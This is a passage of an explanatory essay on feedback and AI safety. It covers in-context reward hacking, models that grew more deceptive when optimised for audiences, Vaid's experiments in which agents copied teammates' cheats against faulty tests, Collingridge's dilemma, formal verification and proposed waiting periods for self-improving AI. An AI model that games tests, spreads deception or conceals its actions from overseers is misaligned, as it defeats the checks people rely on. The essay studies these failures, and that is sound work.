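- People will keep improving open-loop AI, so it can become dangerous too.

The language model that reads its own notes is the hardest of these cases for the proposal, because AI agents work by reading the results of their own commands. A rule against reading those results would have stopped Gemini CLI from looking for the missing folder, the one check that could have saved Gupta's files. A better proposal would separate feedback that changes an agent's next action from feedback that changes the agent itself. A thermostat turns a gas furnace on or off according to the temperature, but it never rewrites its own rule. Worley's argument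 is much stronger for agents that can rewrite their own rules.

One reader objected that the proposal achieves safety by crippling what AI can do. Worley agreed and replied that most AI safety policies do the same. Another reader pointed out that factories have run closed-loop systems with neural networks since the mid-1990s. These systems predict how a process will respond and choose the best adjustment, but engineers limit how far, how fast and in which direction each control may move. For example, a controller might be allowed to set a valve anywhere between 20 and 80 percent open, but to move it by at most 2 percentage points a minute.

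This is good evidence that people can run a powerful feedback loop safely inside fixed limits. But factory engineers know every control the system can move, and the system can't edit its own limits. Nobody had set such limits for the PocketOS agent, which could do whatever the token it found allowed. An AI that rewrites its own program might also remove a limit.

### Chasing a score

Better feedback can make an agent more harmful even if the agent never changes its own program, as happened with LuValle and colleagues' inverted controller. A more common problem is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

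*LCO* (2026), a paper on safer AI agents, defines a form of this that takes place within a single task, using a term from Pan and colleagues (2024), "in-context reward hacking". It occurs when

R_h(τ_t) > R_h(τ_1) but R_s(τ_t) < R_s(τ_1)

Suppose an agent has to get people to read an article. It posts a headline, sees how many people clicked, and tries another. By the fifth attempt, clicks have tripled, but the headline is false. The agent learned to do this from the click counts in its own conversation, without any retraining. *LCO* proposes subtracting a penalty for side effects at every step, but this requires a person or system that can detect them.

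El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences and measured what else changed.

| Simulated audience | What the models gained | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| shoppers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| voters | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| social media users | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

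This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so disinformation could have nearly tripled and still be rare. Simulated shoppers may also be easier to fool than real ones, although the update that made GPT-4o more flattering suggests that approval from real people can have a similar effect. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that the problem comes from having a capable model optimise a stand-in measure at all, rather than from particular training choices.

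### Cheating that spreads

Agents that work together also get feedback from one another's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to see how they use this feedback. The agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct program failed. An agent could act honestly by reporting the test or submitting correct code that failed it, or cheat by writing code that passed it, which its instructions forbade.

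Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code, with code that passed the tests labelled "accepted". When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. One example was usually enough:

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
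|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

An agent that sees a teammate cheat can learn both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed the label. When the record noted that an audit had overturned the verdict, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw them cheated. These agents could see that cheating was not allowed, but they could still copy the working code. Deleting a rejected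 cheat from the record would probably be safer than leaving it there with a label.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds, because each agent that copied a cheat became an example to its own neighbours. Imitation did not account for the whole rise, since in a related test, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent.

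Feedback from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating. In one team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, but only 12 did after a teammate warned them about the faulty test, and 2 after a second warning. A warning helped much less if the system had already accepted the cheat, and 82 percent of agents still cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more than twice as likely as others to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation, but in the networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

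The agents in Vaid's experiment and in El and Zou's received accurate feedback about the wrong thing. The test in Vaid's didn't measure whether a program worked, and sales in El and Zou's didn't measure whether an advertisement was honest. Both results therefore fit the claim that safe action needs feedback about the harm in question. Worley's objection is harder to answer, because an agent with a harmful goal could use accurate feedback about the harm to do more of it.

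### Collingridge's dilemma

Sometimes nobody can get useful feedback in time. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Genus and Stirling quote and review in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only as people turn the technology into products, use it widely and build their lives and businesses around it. Those steps also make the technology hard to withdraw.

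Collingridge's main answer was to choose technologies that are cheap to correct. He distrusted projects, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, that have long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure. Suppose a country can build one large power station for £1,000 million or ten small ones for £120 million each. If the design has a fault that shows only in operation, the country loses £1,000 million on the large station, but only £120 million if it builds the small ones one at a time and stops after the first. If there is no fault, the ten small stations cost £200 million more than the large one. Considering only money, the small stations are the better choice when the chance of such a fault is above about 19 percent.

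Feedback can also hide a mistaken decision. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which planners, to be safe, overestimate the demand for electricity and build enough power stations to meet their forecast. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, so the forecast seems to have been right.

Critics have questioned how general the dilemma is. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that it isn't a true dilemma, and Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology. People often know enough while they can still act. For example, OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model within days because it still had the previous version.

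### Disasters nobody can learn from

Collingridge was concerned with mistakes that are hard to correct, but some mistakes could leave nobody to correct them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Humanity learned to handle fires, epidemics and dangerous animals by trial and error, because these disasters happened many times and always left survivors. With an existential risk, Bostrom writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before any harm occurs.

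An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that people are neither powerful enough to annihilate humanity nor too weak to recover from the errors that are normal in scientific progress. Past recoveries are weak evidence for this, because anyone able to look back on history belongs to a species that has recovered every time, whether fatal errors are impossible or only rare.

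But Bostrom's argument rules out only learning from the final disaster itself, and people may have other evidence. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because people have to decide based on what they know. A trial couldn't have settled the question safely, so people had to rely on physics that earlier experiments had tested.

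Bostrom gives a similar example about particle accelerators, which some feared could destroy the planet. Cosmic rays collide in nature with far more concentrated energy than the accelerators of 2002 could produce, and the planet has survived, which is evidence that those accelerators were safe. Bostrom adds that something other than energy density might matter, in which case the natural collisions would be a poor guide to the risk.

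People acting without feedback on the harm itself can either get feedback earlier, from something similar enough, or rely on an internal model that somebody has tested on something else.

### Simulations, trials, warnings and margins

A simulation lets an agent make a fatal mistake without killing anyone. Pilots can practise for a runaway tail trim, and engineers can crash thousands of simulated aircraft before building a real one. But the feedback comes from the programmer's model of the process, so it can't reveal anything the programmer left out. A simulation of the Moerdijk reactor based on the old catalyst tests would have predicted that the operators could heat it safely.

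A small trial can produce surprises because it takes place in the real world, but it is much less informative about rare harm. If none of 1,000 people in a trial is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, 300,000 of 100 million users would be harmed. Some harm also appears only at full scale. For example, a company that tested Vaid's agents one at a time would have concluded that they rarely cheat.

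A reversible trial limits damage only while it can still be reversed. Railway's 48-hour undo period, for example, does not help a customer who notices the missing data on the third day.

Warning signs help when mild versions of a disaster usually come before the severe one. If one in 30 occurrences of a fault is fatal, the first occurrence is a near miss 29 times out of 30, but if half are fatal, the first is fatal half the time and there is no warning. Somebody also has to recognise the sign, and Madsen and colleagues found that airlines learned only from near misses that looked dangerous. An AI that concealed what it was doing, as Worley fears, could remove these warning signs.

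A safety margin is extra strength beyond the expected need, so that a system can survive disturbances nobody has identified. Its size still depends on an estimate of the likely load. Suppose a lift never carries more than 1,000 kg and its cable can hold 3,000 kg. If rust reduces that capacity by 300 kg every year, the cable will be too weak for a full load before the end of the seventh year. Every ride will feel normal until then, so someone has to measure how much of the margin is left. Walkerton's operators could have checked their margin by measuring the chlorine residual, but they seldom did.

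### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof can rule out a failure before it has ever happened. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and a partner, Theorem, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

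Programmers normally look for crashes by fuzz testing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs. Each run gives feedback about one input. Claude instead proved that 239 of these test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. A separate program, Rocq, checked each proof, so nobody had to trust Claude's account of its work.

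The guarantee applies to those 239 programs, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. According to EconoTimes, it doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries. A program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer every time. The proof also may not hold on a real processor that differs from the model, and only tests on real processors can reveal such a difference.

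A dispute over cryptographic software shows how easily people can expect too much of the word "verified". Symbolic Software (2026) announced five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells formally verified code. Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, stressing the need to be precise about what a company has verified, against which specification and on what assumptions. Each company has an interest in its own version, but the vulnerabilities and the reply both show that a proof protects only what it covers.

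Outside software, the assumptions are much harder to write down. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that proofs need a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like one. An engineer at Moerdijk could have proved that heating the reactor was safe by assuming that ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst. The logic would have been correct, but the reactor would still have exploded. Proofs are therefore much more useful for verifying the software an AI agent uses than for showing that its actions will not harm people.

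### Waiting before the next step

If nobody can predict what a step will do, people can only pause afterward and check what it did. Pausing is most useful when each step makes the next one bigger, as when AI models help develop their successors.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI development so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of them, quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and could lengthen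 it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

This limit is milder than Worley's moratorium. Amodei notes that companies have for years used AI models for routine work on new ones, such as writing code to filter data, and a complete ban would cover that too. Amodei wants to avoid a series of models that each build the next without human involvement or understanding.

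Delay makes a correcting loop unstable, but it slows a self-reinforcing one. If a new generation of models took 120 days and all research then stopped for 60 more, progress would slow by a third. However, Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their estimates and Lifland's are below.

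| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

The longer wait is 60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimates and 60 days in Gould and Bostock's. Both used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm that the model is right. In the same model, the effect of a delay depends on where in the loop it falls. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continues would gain only two or three days.

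Critics consider these delays far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car. Häggström supposes that dangerous capabilities might be six model generations away, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement, and favours pausing now to seek one. Amodei believes a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

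Waiting also produces no feedback by itself. Ferrell's operators stopped after each movement because they knew a picture of the robot hand would arrive a few seconds later. Amodei's plan includes outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block dangerous models, so people would be examining the models during the wait and could act on what they found. But they could find only problems that appear in that time. A model with a fault that took six months to appear would pass even a 90-day wait, and could spend the next three months helping to build its successor.
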